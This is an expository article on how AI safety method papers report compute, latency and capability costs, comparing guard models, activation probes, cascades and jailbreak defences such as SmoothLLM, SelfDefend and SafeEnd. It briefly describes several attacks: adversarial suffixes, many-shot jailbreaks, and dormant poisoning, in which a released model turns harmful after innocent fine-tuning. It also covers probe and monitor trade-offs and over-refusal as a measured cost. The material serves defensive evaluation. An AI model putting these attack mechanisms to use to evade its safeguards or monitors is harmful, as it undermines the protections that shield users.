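# Reporting Compute, Latency and Capability Costs in AI Safety Method Papers

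## What a safety method can cost and how the costs are measured

A safety method is any technique meant to make an AI model, or the service built around it, less likely to cause harm. Developers of large language models often use several at once. For example, they may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second model that checks the first model's inputs and outputs, attach small classifiers to the model's internal signals, or have the model write several answers and keep the safest. Each of these methods requires more computing power, makes the user wait longer, or makes the model less useful for ordinary work.

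Researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax. The discussion site LessWrong defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned (roughly, that it acts as people intend) relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This includes money, developer time, extra compute and lost performance. Nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version if the tax is zero, while alignment is impossible in practice if it destroys all the system's performance. Real methods fall somewhere in between, and developers choosing among safeguards on a fixed compute budget most need to know where. A guard that blocks slightly more attacks than its rival may be a poor choice if it uses a thousand times as much compute.

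### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one run of the model over a token is a forward pass. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the two approximations that most cost estimates use. For a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D tokens of training text:

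- a forward pass costs about 2N FLOPs per token;
- training costs about 6ND FLOPs in total.

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token in a model with N parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the total is about 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token.

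A model with 70 billion parameters takes 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to process each token, so a request with a 300-token prompt and a 700-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model of the same size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Each token takes three times as much compute in training as in use, so the compute used to serve such a model would match its training compute after 4.2 trillion tokens.

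Choosing N takes some care with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts only the active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) does the same when estimating training compute. The total and active counts can differ greatly. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 30 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion per token, so it needs fewer FLOPs per token than an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters.

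The 2N rule also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller formula for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta: 1.4 × 10¹¹ × S + 1,310,720 × S² FLOPs for a text of S tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the second term adds less than 4%. At about 107,000 tokens, it equals the first, so the total is double what the 2N rule gives.

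### Where the costs fall

Safety training changes the model's parameters before release, for example by further training on examples of good refusals, and most of the compute it adds is used at that stage. By the 6ND rule, training the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of such examples takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than 0.01% of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own answers, takes more compute than 6ND suggests because the model must first generate those answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also counts forward passes for a reward model that scores the answers and a critic that estimates the expected score. After release, the model uses the same compute per token as before, but more per answer if the training has made its answers longer.

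A guard model, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs, adds compute to every request it checks. A guard with 8 billion parameters uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, about 11% of what the 70-billion-parameter model uses. That percentage is the inference overhead, the extra compute needed to serve a model with the method, relative to serving it without. Recurring compute soon exceeds one-off compute. This guard would use as much compute as the safety training in the example above after 2.6 billion tokens, or 2.6 million requests of 1,000 tokens each.

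The compute a guard uses depends on how much text it processes as well as on its size. A guard that rereads the whole answer so far after every ten-token sentence processes 1,360 tokens to check a 160-token answer, unless it stores its earlier computations. Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and they use more compute the longer the reasoning is. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) proposes a guard that gives its verdict in a single pass, however hard the case.

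Probes avoid most of this overhead. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes while producing an answer. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested on Llama-3.3-70B needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 FLOPs per token, about a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter guard needs. Collecting the activations also adds little delay. On a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight, not counting the probe itself. These savings depend on already having the activations. Running the text through a second large model to obtain them requires a full forward pass, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) warns that the efficiency advantage of probes does not directly carry over to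 this case.

Probes use less compute than language-model monitors but are less accurate. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, with thresholds set so that 1% of harmless cases raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A cascade combines the two approaches by running a low-compute check on all traffic and passing only suspicious or uncertain cases to a high-compute one. In the same tests, an 8-billion-parameter monitor used alone did no better than a cascade that sent it only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain.

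Some safety methods sample two or more answers from the main model and release the one that scores highest under some rule. Writing two answers takes twice as much compute as writing one, even though one is discarded. The model needs to process the prompt only once, but scoring the answers takes additional compute.

The table applies the 2N rule to these cases for a main model with 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the guard processes each token once and that the conversations it receives in the cascade have average length.

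| Safeguard | Extra FLOPs per token | Inference overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | none | 0% |
| Attention probe | 1.6 × 10⁴ | about 0.00001% |
| Probe, plus an 8B guard on 40% of conversations | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 4.6% |
| 8B guard on all conversations | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 11% |
| Two answers instead of one | 1.4 × 10¹¹, on answer tokens only | up to 100%, plus scoring |

A developer who has set aside 5% of serving compute for safeguards can afford the cascade but not the guard on all traffic.

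### Why equal compute can mean unequal delay

Latency is the time a user waits for a response. A model processes the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time, so engineers measure the time to the first token and the time to the last. According to *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025), the time to the first token matters for interactive use, and the time to the last matters for tasks such as code completion, where a partial answer has little value. If a service hides the model's reasoning, the user sees nothing until the reasoning ends, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) also measures the time to the first visible token.

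Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that given hardware serves per second. Raising it usually increases latency, as *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) notes, because hardware works most efficiently on many requests at once. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, a step takes as long as the slower of two operations: reading the parameters from memory, which takes the same time for any number of requests, and doing the arithmetic, which takes longer with every request. As long as the memory read is slower, extra requests add almost no time. For example, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that their guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters and scores an answer token by token, takes 22.2 milliseconds per step when it checks one answer and 23.7 when it checks 64 at once, which is 7% more time for 64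 times the arithmetic. A paper could truthfully report the time per token as 23.7 milliseconds or, dividing by 64, as 0.37.

The delay a safety check adds depends on when it runs as well as how long it takes. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a guard that checks an answer sentence by sentence. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the main model pauses during every check, the total delay is 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If it writes the next chunk while the guard checks the previous one, the total delay falls to 36 milliseconds, because only the final check keeps the user waiting. The guard uses the same compute in both arrangements.

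The overlap works only while the guard keeps up with the main model. At 160 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, which leaves time for the check. At 320 tokens per second, it takes about 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls behind and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. A figure for the whole answer also doesn't show the wait at the start. At 40 tokens per second, the first chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write, and the user sees none of it until the guard has approved it.

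Real systems hide less of the delay than this simulation does. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026), models checked for conflicts between a user's request and higher-ranking instructions. On harmless requests, checking the input while the model wrote its answer raised the median wait by 17%, from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds. Reviewing the finished draft before release instead raised it by 48%, to 69.4 seconds, but also caught failures that appear only in the answer.

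When a check running in parallel with the main model finds a problem, the compute already spent on the answer is wasted, so OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, recommends checking first when starting the main model is too costly or risky. A service can also remove the delay from checking by showing text before it is checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, describes such a setting and warns that users may see inappropriate text until the scan finishes.

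Papers sometimes report delay as a percentage, which is easy to confuse with inference overhead. *ADTGuard* (2026) divides the average request time with its safeguard by the average time without it and subtracts one. Applying the same formula to FLOPs could give a very different number.

### Lost usefulness

The capability delta is the change in a model's score on useful tasks when a developer applies the method. Safety training alters the model itself, so it can raise or lower any score. A guard or probe leaves the main model unchanged but makes the system less useful when it blocks answers that it should have let through. The over-refusal rate measures this loss as the share of harmless requests that the protected system refuses. Yu and colleagues report a similar measure, the share of safe answers wrongly flagged, which averaged 7.41% for SentGuard over five benchmarks. One of the five,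 XSTest, consists partly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the rate on everyday requests could well be lower.

### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

FLOPs, parameter count, latency and throughput are cost indicators, each measuring part of a method's cost. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a broader division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline, including refusals of legitimate requests. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

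Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Early versions did worse on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and he thought most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The process took about nine months the first time and about three months later on, when the tools were already built. A paper that reports only FLOPs would miss most of the development cost and all of the time.

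Kokotajlo's earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) draws a similar division by comparing a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon. Which kind matters most depends on the contest. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first project past a certain level of ability gains a decisive lead, and a system twice as capable at half the price loses because it arrives 100 days late.

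The two schemes treat running costs differently. A guard that adds 11% to serving compute and never blocks harmless content makes a product less cost-competitive in Kokotajlo's sense. It doesn't fit neatly into any of Leike's three definitions, because the model loses no ability and the guard keeps using extra compute after development ends. Leike's scheme covers it only through his suggestion that developers express lost performance as extra compute.

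## What safety papers report about cost

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences against them and compiled a table showing which of ten earlier works had measured over-refusal, lost performance and inference cost. Four of the ten are papers that each proposed a defence, and six are benchmarks. According to the table, none of them measured inference cost.

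This evidence suggests that safety method papers don't report how much compute or time their methods take to run, but the defence papers only partly support this.

### Checking the table against the papers

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), one of the four defences, is based on the observation that the strings that some attackers append to a prompt usually stop working if a few characters change. It makes N copies of each prompt, randomly alters some characters in each and has the model answer all of them. A checker labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the user receives one of the answers that match the majority label.

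The SmoothLLM paper lists efficiency as one of four requirements for a defence and has a section of results on it. The method needs N times as many queries as an undefended model, with N usually no higher than 20. At N = 2, or one extra query, randomly replacing 10% of the characters cut the success rate of an automated attack from 52% to about 3% on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and from 98% to about 14% on Vicuna, another open model.

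The "missing" mark is therefore wrong under the ordinary meaning of inference cost. It is defensible only under Zhang and colleagues' narrow definition, which counts extra input and output tokens, because Robey's team counted queries. Even then, queries convert easily into tokens, since N queries of similar length use about N times as many tokens as one. When Zhang's team ran SmoothLLM, it used about six times as many tokens as an undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

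The paper is less helpful where it compares the number of queries used by the defence and the attack. The attack takes about 256,000 queries to produce one working string, and Robey and colleagues conclude that their defence is generally five to six orders of magnitude more efficient. At N = 20 the ratio is 12,800, or about four orders of magnitude. It is also the wrong ratio for a developer, who runs the defence on every request, including harmless ones. A service with a million requests a day and N = 10 would run nine million extra queries daily, enough to produce about 35 attack strings.

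SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful, because the model is answering garbled prompts. With 5% of the characters changed and N = 20, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, Robey's team tried answering the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, instead of returning an answer to an altered copy. This restored performance on a test of instruction following to the undefended level, but it requires one more query. Readers therefore need both capability scores and query counts to compare the two versions fairly.

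SelfDefend, another of the four, has two papers. Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed it in February 2024 in *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*. A second model, the shadow, checks each prompt while the main model generates its answer. It outputs "No" if it finds nothing harmful and otherwise repeats the harmful part. The paper calls the delay for ordinary users negligible because one word takes very little time to generate, but it reports no timings. The team manually tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with one example of each of three kinds of jailbreak, plus one harmless sentence repeated five times. Zhang's team cites this version, and the mark is correct for it.

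Four months later, *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did measure the delay. With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the shadow, over 95% of normal prompts had no extra delay in three of four configurations. Jailbreak prompts took longer because they give the shadow more to write, adding 0.06 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 0.35 seconds with GPT-4. A dedicated shadow, tuned from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, added 0 to 0.01 seconds on normal prompts and at most 0.39 seconds on attacks. A table drawn up in 2026 could have included these figures.

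A defense can add compute without adding delay. Suppose the tuned shadow protects a main model of the same size, and a request has a 300-token prompt and a 700-token answer. The shadow must process at least the 300 prompt tokens, so by the 2N rule it adds at least 30% to the request's compute.

The four defences in the table are a small sample. Wang and colleagues counted more than a dozen new defences in the year before their paper. All four also act while the model is in use, so the table leaves out papers on safety training.

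The two teams also define an efficient defence differently, and each definition favours the method proposed in that team's own paper. Wang's team rated twenty defences, or families of defences, on whether they add more than a negligible delay, reasoning from how each one works. SmoothLLM fails this test, but most methods that retrain the model pass because a retrained model answers as fast as before. Robey's team defines efficiency as avoiding retraining and using few queries, so SmoothLLM passes and the retraining methods fail.

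### Seven papers side by side

More recent papers report cost in more varied ways, and some still describe it with adjectives. *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) presents a defence for models that read images as well as text. A Shield agent sorts each request into one of 45 policy categories and advises on how to answer, and a Responder writes the answer. An Evaluator grades the answer, and if it breaks the policy, a Reflector explains the fault so the Responder can try again. A request whose first draft fails can therefore take five model calls, compared with one for an undefended model.

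The paper recommends using the Shield alone as robust protection "with minimal overhead" but doesn't quantify the overhead. Even this setup adds a call that processes the image and the full list of categories. The benefit also varies, and with both the Shield and the Reflector on, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 63% of the time, the same as with no defence.

Other papers report how much time a method adds. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEnd, a method for countering attackers who fill a prompt with dozens of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. SafeEnd adds one example of a refusal after the user's question. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks on two benchmarks from 76.7% to 2.8%. It added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt containing 64 invented exchanges,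 while a competing method that generates and ranks five candidate answers added about 7.5 seconds.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) trains guard models to state what the user is trying to achieve before judging whether the prompt is harmful. It measures accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The fastest guard scored 0.792 on average and took 4.66 milliseconds per prompt. The most accurate one, which reasons in writing first, scored 0.836 and took 25.28 milliseconds. Both have 8 billion parameters, so choosing the second would take more than five times as much GPU time for an F1 gain of 0.044.

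The natural unit of cost for methods that act during training is the training step. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies open models that an attacker has altered to behave well at release but turn harmful once somebody fine-tunes them on innocent data. Its Lookahead Defense previews each update before applying it, and adds a penalty if the update would make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests or more likely to refuse similar harmless ones. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the defense cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 92.5% to 1.0%.

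Each step took 3.16 seconds on one GPU, and peak memory was 32.6 gigabytes. Lee's team also compared several ways of making the preview, and the compute measurement helped them choose. Reconstructing the optimiser's update exactly would take 260 times as much computation as the shortcut they chose, and the shortcut's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real update's effects.

The next table compares these papers with the older ones. The papers were chosen to show the range of practice, not sampled at random, so the table can't show how common each practice is. SmoothLLM and SelfDefend are included for historical context because their tests used models that developers have long since replaced. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

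| Method | Training compute | Inference overhead | Latency or throughput | Capability delta | Over-refusal | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (2023) | none needed | N times the queries | timed against the attack | −6.4 points on PIQA (Llama 2, N = 20) | – | GPT-4 |
| SelfDefend, first paper (2024) | none needed | second model reads every prompt | "negligible", not timed | main model unchanged | one harmless prompt tried | GPT-4 |
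| SelfDefend, full paper (2024) | tuning on data from 38,961 prompts | second model reads every prompt | 0–0.01 s on normal prompts | main model unchanged | pass rate for normal prompts down 2.77% (GPT-4) | GPT-4 |
| Agentic Moderation (2025) | none needed | up to five model calls instead of one | "minimal overhead" | tested on attacks only | tested on attacks only | 11B |
| SafeEnd (2026) | none needed | one example added to every prompt | 0.05 s on a 64-exchange prompt | −0.3 on an average of seven benchmarks (8B) | 9.0% to 9.2% (8B) | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro; timed on 8B |
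| Intent-trained guards (2026) | – | guard reads every prompt | 4.66 to 25.28 ms per prompt, batched | main model unchanged | counted within F1 | 12B |
| Lookahead Defense (2026) | 3.16 s per step | none | no change | +0.9 points on GSM8K (3B) | 3.2% to 7.6% (3B) | 8B; timed on 3B |

Five of the seven papers quantify the overhead of running or training with their method, but they use four different measures: extra queries, seconds added to a prompt, time per prompt in a batched run, and seconds per training step. Only SelfDefend and SafeEnd use the same measure, seconds added to a prompt. None of the five figures is in FLOPs.

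### Why the figures cannot be compared

Suppose a developer ranks the three methods of 2026 by the times in the table. The fastest intent-trained guard comes first at 4.66 milliseconds, SafeEnd second at 0.05 seconds and Lookahead Defense last at 3.16 seconds. Over a million requests, Lookahead Defense moves from last place to first:

- Lookahead Defense adds about 0.43 seconds to each training step, or 14 minutes over a run of 2,000 steps. It adds nothing after that, however many requests arrive.
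- The guard takes 4.66 milliseconds for each request, or 1.3 hours of GPU time in all.
- SafeEnd takes 0.05 seconds for each request, or almost 14 hours, if each request has the GPU to itself.

The new order isn't reliable either, because the guard and Lookahead Defense ran on different GPUs and the 0.05-second figure is for an unusually long prompt.

The time per prompt that Ferrao and colleagues report for their guard measures throughput. They ran the prompts from all their benchmarks as one batch on a single GPU, so the figure is in effect the total time divided by the number of prompts. One of their guards writes 25.8 tokens per prompt and takes 5.52 milliseconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds per token. The HaloGuard 2.0 guard, which has a tenth as many parameters, took 22.2 milliseconds for a single step when it checked one answer at a time. A user would therefore probably wait longer than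 5.52 milliseconds for the larger guard's verdict.

The figures are useful as measures of throughput. The fastest guard handles about 215 prompts per second on that GPU, and the most accurate one handles about 40. The paper names the GPU and the version of the serving software and reports how many tokens each guard generates, so another team could repeat the measurement. But the paper presents the figures as latency because a guard's latency directly delays responses, and a batched run doesn't measure that delay.

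SafeEnd's figure of 0.05 seconds depends on the prompt. If the added refusal is as long as one of the 64 invented exchanges, it lengthens the attacker's part of the prompt by less than 2%, but it could double the length of an ordinary 50-token question. Most users never send a prompt like the attacker's, so a developer would also want the figure for ordinary prompts.

A defence can affect response time more by changing the length of the answer than by lengthening the prompt. In-context defence, also in the table of missing costs, places examples of safe behaviour in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that it added about 0.3 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. On the same model, Zhang's team found that it cut the time for ordinary questions by 19%, because the answers became 19% shorter. Both results can be right, because the extra examples take time to process but can also lead the model to write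 less. A developer who read only one of the two papers would be wrong about whether the defence slows down or speeds up some requests.

Lee and colleagues report that Lookahead Defense increases the time per fine-tuning step by no more than 17%, measured against the fastest of four other defences. Their comparison doesn't include fine-tuning without a defence, so the overhead can only be roughly estimated. SafeDelta, one of the four, adjusts the model only after fine-tuning has finished, so its 2.73 seconds per step should be close to the undefended time. That puts the overhead of Lookahead Defense at about 16%. This estimate leaves out the one-off work of building the 50 reference examples that the method needs.

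Training times in hours are even harder to use. Chen's team reports that two rival methods, which retrain the model on multi-turn conversations, took 5.5 and 4.2 hours. The table with these figures doesn't give the number or type of GPUs. Eight GPUs can do eight times as much computation in 5.5 hours as one, so the hours alone don't establish how much compute each method used.

An average over several benchmarks can almost hide a loss on one of them, even though many papers measure lost usefulness on the same benchmarks, which seems to make their scores easier to compare. SafeEnd lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average over seven benchmarks from 33.9 to 33.6. Six of the seven scores are percentages, but MT-Bench, which tests the quality of conversation, uses a ten-point scale. One of the retraining methods lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.1 to 6.6, a loss of 7%, and this lowered the seven-benchmark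 average by only 0.07 points.

Reported over-refusal rates differ between papers even for the same model on the same test. Chen's team found that Llama-3.1-8B with no defence refused 9.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Zhang's team, which used a language model to classify the responses, reported 4.8% full refusals and 11.2% partial refusals. SafeEnd raised the rate by 0.2 percentage points in Chen's tests, much less than the difference between the two teams' baselines, so the increase is meaningful only relative to Chen's own baseline.

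A defence can appear to raise or lower over-refusal depending on the baseline. The 3-billion-parameter model that Lee's team poisoned refused 18.8% of XSTest prompts before fine-tuning, 3.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.6% after fine-tuning with Lookahead Defense. The defence therefore more than doubled over-refusal relative to ordinary fine-tuning, although the rate was still less than half that of the model as released. Ordinary fine-tuning is the better baseline for measuring the defence's effect, because the developer would have fine-tuned the model anyway.

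Zhang's team warns that its absolute figures depend on the serving infrastructure, the batch size, the reuse of stored computations and the model's numerical precision, and asks readers to treat them as relative comparisons. This works within one paper, where every defence runs on the same setup, but it doesn't help a developer choose between methods from two different papers.

### Small models, and smaller ones for the timings

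Most of the recent figures come from models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Lee's team stopped at 8 billion because poisoning models and repeatedly fine-tuning them takes so much compute. Zhang's team defended six open models, which it describes as having 7 to 9 billion parameters. It says that large closed systems may show different trade-offs between safety, usefulness and cost.

Several papers also measure cost on a smaller model than the largest one they protect. Chen's team tested SafeEnd's safety and effect on usefulness with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but timed it only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Lee's team tested Lookahead Defense on models of up to 8 billion parameters and timed it on one with 3 billion. A reader could easily assume that the cost figures in such a paper apply to the largest model tested.

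Researchers outside the companies that run closed models can do little more than time the responses, as Wang's team did with GPT-4, and count the tokens. They can't see how many other requests share the hardware, so a delay measured on one day may reflect how busy the service was. They also can't apply the 2N rule to GPT-4, because OpenAI has never published its parameter count.

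## The case for requiring total compute

None of the overhead figures in the last section was in FLOPs, and readers couldn't use them to compare different kinds of methods. One proposed remedy is to require every paper to report the total FLOPs behind its result, including failed runs. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made the basic case for reporting this figure, though they wrote about machine learning in general and asked for a new norm more than a rule.

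Schwartz's team worried that researchers were relying on more computing power to get better results. The compute used to train leading models had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while public leaderboards ranked models by accuracy and left out the compute they used. The team called this style of research Red AI, and called work that gets new results without using more compute Green AI. They thought both were valuable. But when a paper reports its total compute, other researchers can judge whether an improvement justified the compute and try to match it with less. Students and small laboratories can also judge whether they have the resources to repeat the work.

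"Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences to show how little attention efficiency received. The main contribution claimed was an improvement in accuracy or a similar measure in 90% of the papers from ACL (computational linguistics), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). A paper can aim for accuracy and still state its compute, so this is evidence about researchers' aims rather than their reporting. The sample is also small. If it was split equally among the conferences, one paper shifts a conference's share by five percentage points.

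The argument is stronger for comparisons between methods. Schwartz and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the choice of the better model depended heavily on how much compute was available for development. Safety papers face the same problem. Suppose a team trains a model 20 times with slightly different settings and publishes the run with the lowest attack success rate. If the settings make no real difference, and the rate varies only by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the 20 runs will on average look about 3.7 points better than a typical one. A rival method run only once has no such advantage. Readers can allow for this only if they know there were 20 runs.

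### Three factors in the cost of a result

Schwartz's team expressed the cost of a result R as a product of three factors:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

- E is the cost of processing one example, which grows with the size of the model.
- D is the number of examples in the training data, which sets how many times the model must process one.
- H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far each step changes the model, and finding good ones usually means training the model again and again.

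Total compute is proportional to each factor. Papers usually describe the model and the data, but Schwartz and colleagues note that the number of experiments is often underreported. That number can be very large. One Google team trained over 12,800 networks while searching for a better design, and a DeepMind team tried 1,500 combinations of settings for a single language model.

We can apply the formula to the safety training in the first section, in which a 70-billion-parameter model learns from 100 million tokens of good refusals. If these are 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the 6ND rule gives E = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per example. Multiplying by D = 100,000 examples gives 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for one run. If the team tried 20 settings, H is 20 and the total is 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A paper that reported only the final run's compute would leave out 95% of this total.

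The formula is a simplification, as Schwartz's team acknowledge. It assumes that every setting takes the same amount of compute to try, and it leaves out the number of training passes over the data. A second pass over the 100,000 examples would double the compute without changing E, D or H.

### Why FLOPs and not time, energy or parameters

A useful measure of cost should give the same answer in different laboratories, at different times and on different hardware. Schwartz's team considered five candidates and rejected four of them:

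- Carbon emissions depend on how the local power stations generate electricity.
- Electricity use depends on the hardware.
- Running time depends on the hardware too, and on whatever else the machine is doing.
- The number of parameters doesn't depend on the hardware, but models use their parameters differently. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has more parameters than the later ResNet but needs far fewer FLOPs.

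Laboratories can calculate FLOPs from a model's design, so two laboratories with different GPUs should get the same count. FLOP counts would have helped compare the guard and the training defence in the last section, which were timed on different GPUs. FLOPs are also closely related to the energy a computation uses. Schwartz and colleagues add that FLOPs correlate strongly with running time, although critics object that they can mispredict speed.

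Proponents of the measure accept that it has two limits. It ignores memory, which can determine whether a researcher can run a method at all. It also depends on how well the software is written, since two implementations of the same model can perform very different amounts of computation.

### What belongs in the total

A requirement to report total compute needs a rule about what counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such rules. The principles were written with laws in mind that place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a cost or compute threshold. These laws give developers a reason to count as little as possible.

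Their first principle is to count everything the developer spent on the project, including on preparing data, training models it later discarded and training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learned from. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

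The next table applies this principle to the refusal training. It assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model first wrote five candidate answers to each of the 100,000 prompts, that the team kept the best, and that the team then tested each of the 20 trained models on 10,000 requests. Prompts have 300 tokens and answers have 700. The table also assumes that the training saved memory by discarding the intermediate numbers from each forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. Osband (2026) notes in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* that recomputation increases the compute needed for the backward pass relative to the forward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises training compute from 6ND to 8ND.

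| Item | FLOPs (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|
| Final training run, by the 6ND rule | 4.2 |
| Recomputation during the final run | 1.4 |
| The 19 other runs, with recomputation | 106.4 |
| Writing five candidate answers per prompt | 5.3 |
| Testing the 20 trained models | 2.8 |
| Total | 120.1 |

The total is 29 times the compute of the final run, but only about 0.2% of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The choice of counting rule therefore affects the reported figure far more than the precision of the arithmetic does. Casper and colleagues criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for counting only the end-to-end training and excluding recomputation and discarded branches. Those exclusions would leave only the first row of the table.

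Casper and colleagues let developers leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that other people made and released for free. This suits safety papers well because a developer who adopts a safety method already has a model to protect, so the compute used to pretrain that model is not part of the compute the method adds.

The second exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable. One of the examples given is training a model to refuse criminal requests, so the exemption could bring the total in the table to zero. The exemption makes sense for a legal threshold, because counting safety work would give developers a reason to do less of it. But a research paper triggers no legal duty, and a reader who wants to know how much compute a safety method uses needs the figures that the exemption removes.

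Another of the principles shows a weakness in asking for FLOPs alone. Casper's team want separate thresholds for money and compute because developers can trade one for the other. They can generate text with a model, which takes a lot of compute but little money, or pay people to write it, which is expensive but uses no compute. If paid experts had written the refusals in the example, the row for candidate answers would fall to zero and the method's total FLOPs would drop, however much the experts charged.

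The principles also allow reasonable estimates if the developer explains them in an itemised report. This would help researchers who test their methods on closed models and can't count the FLOPs. They could estimate the compute from the price they paid and the market price of computing power. Itemising matters just as much, because it lets a reader who thinks the 19 other runs are irrelevant subtract them.

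In its checklist, NeurIPS already asks authors to name the type of hardware, give the compute for each experimental run and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. The conference rejects papers without the checklist before review, according to the copy of the form in *Mutual Information Based Re-Trainability Preservation for Pruning and Feature Selection* (2024). But the disclosure about extra compute doesn't have to include an amount, so the team in the example could answer yes without revealing whether the project took twice as much compute as the final run or 29 times as much.

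### Whether requirements change what papers report

Conferences on language processing introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. Authors had to say whether their paper reported each item on the list, such as the average running time and the number of parameters, but they could answer no. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 of these responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. It compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge, Smith and other colleagues had checked by hand for an earlier study, and found that eight of ten items had become more common.

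Some of that rise probably reflects authors overstating what their papers contain. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7% of submissions. The improvement also seems to have happened all at once. Reporting rates barely differed between the four conferences, and Magnusson and colleagues concluded that progress had stalled after the initial rise.

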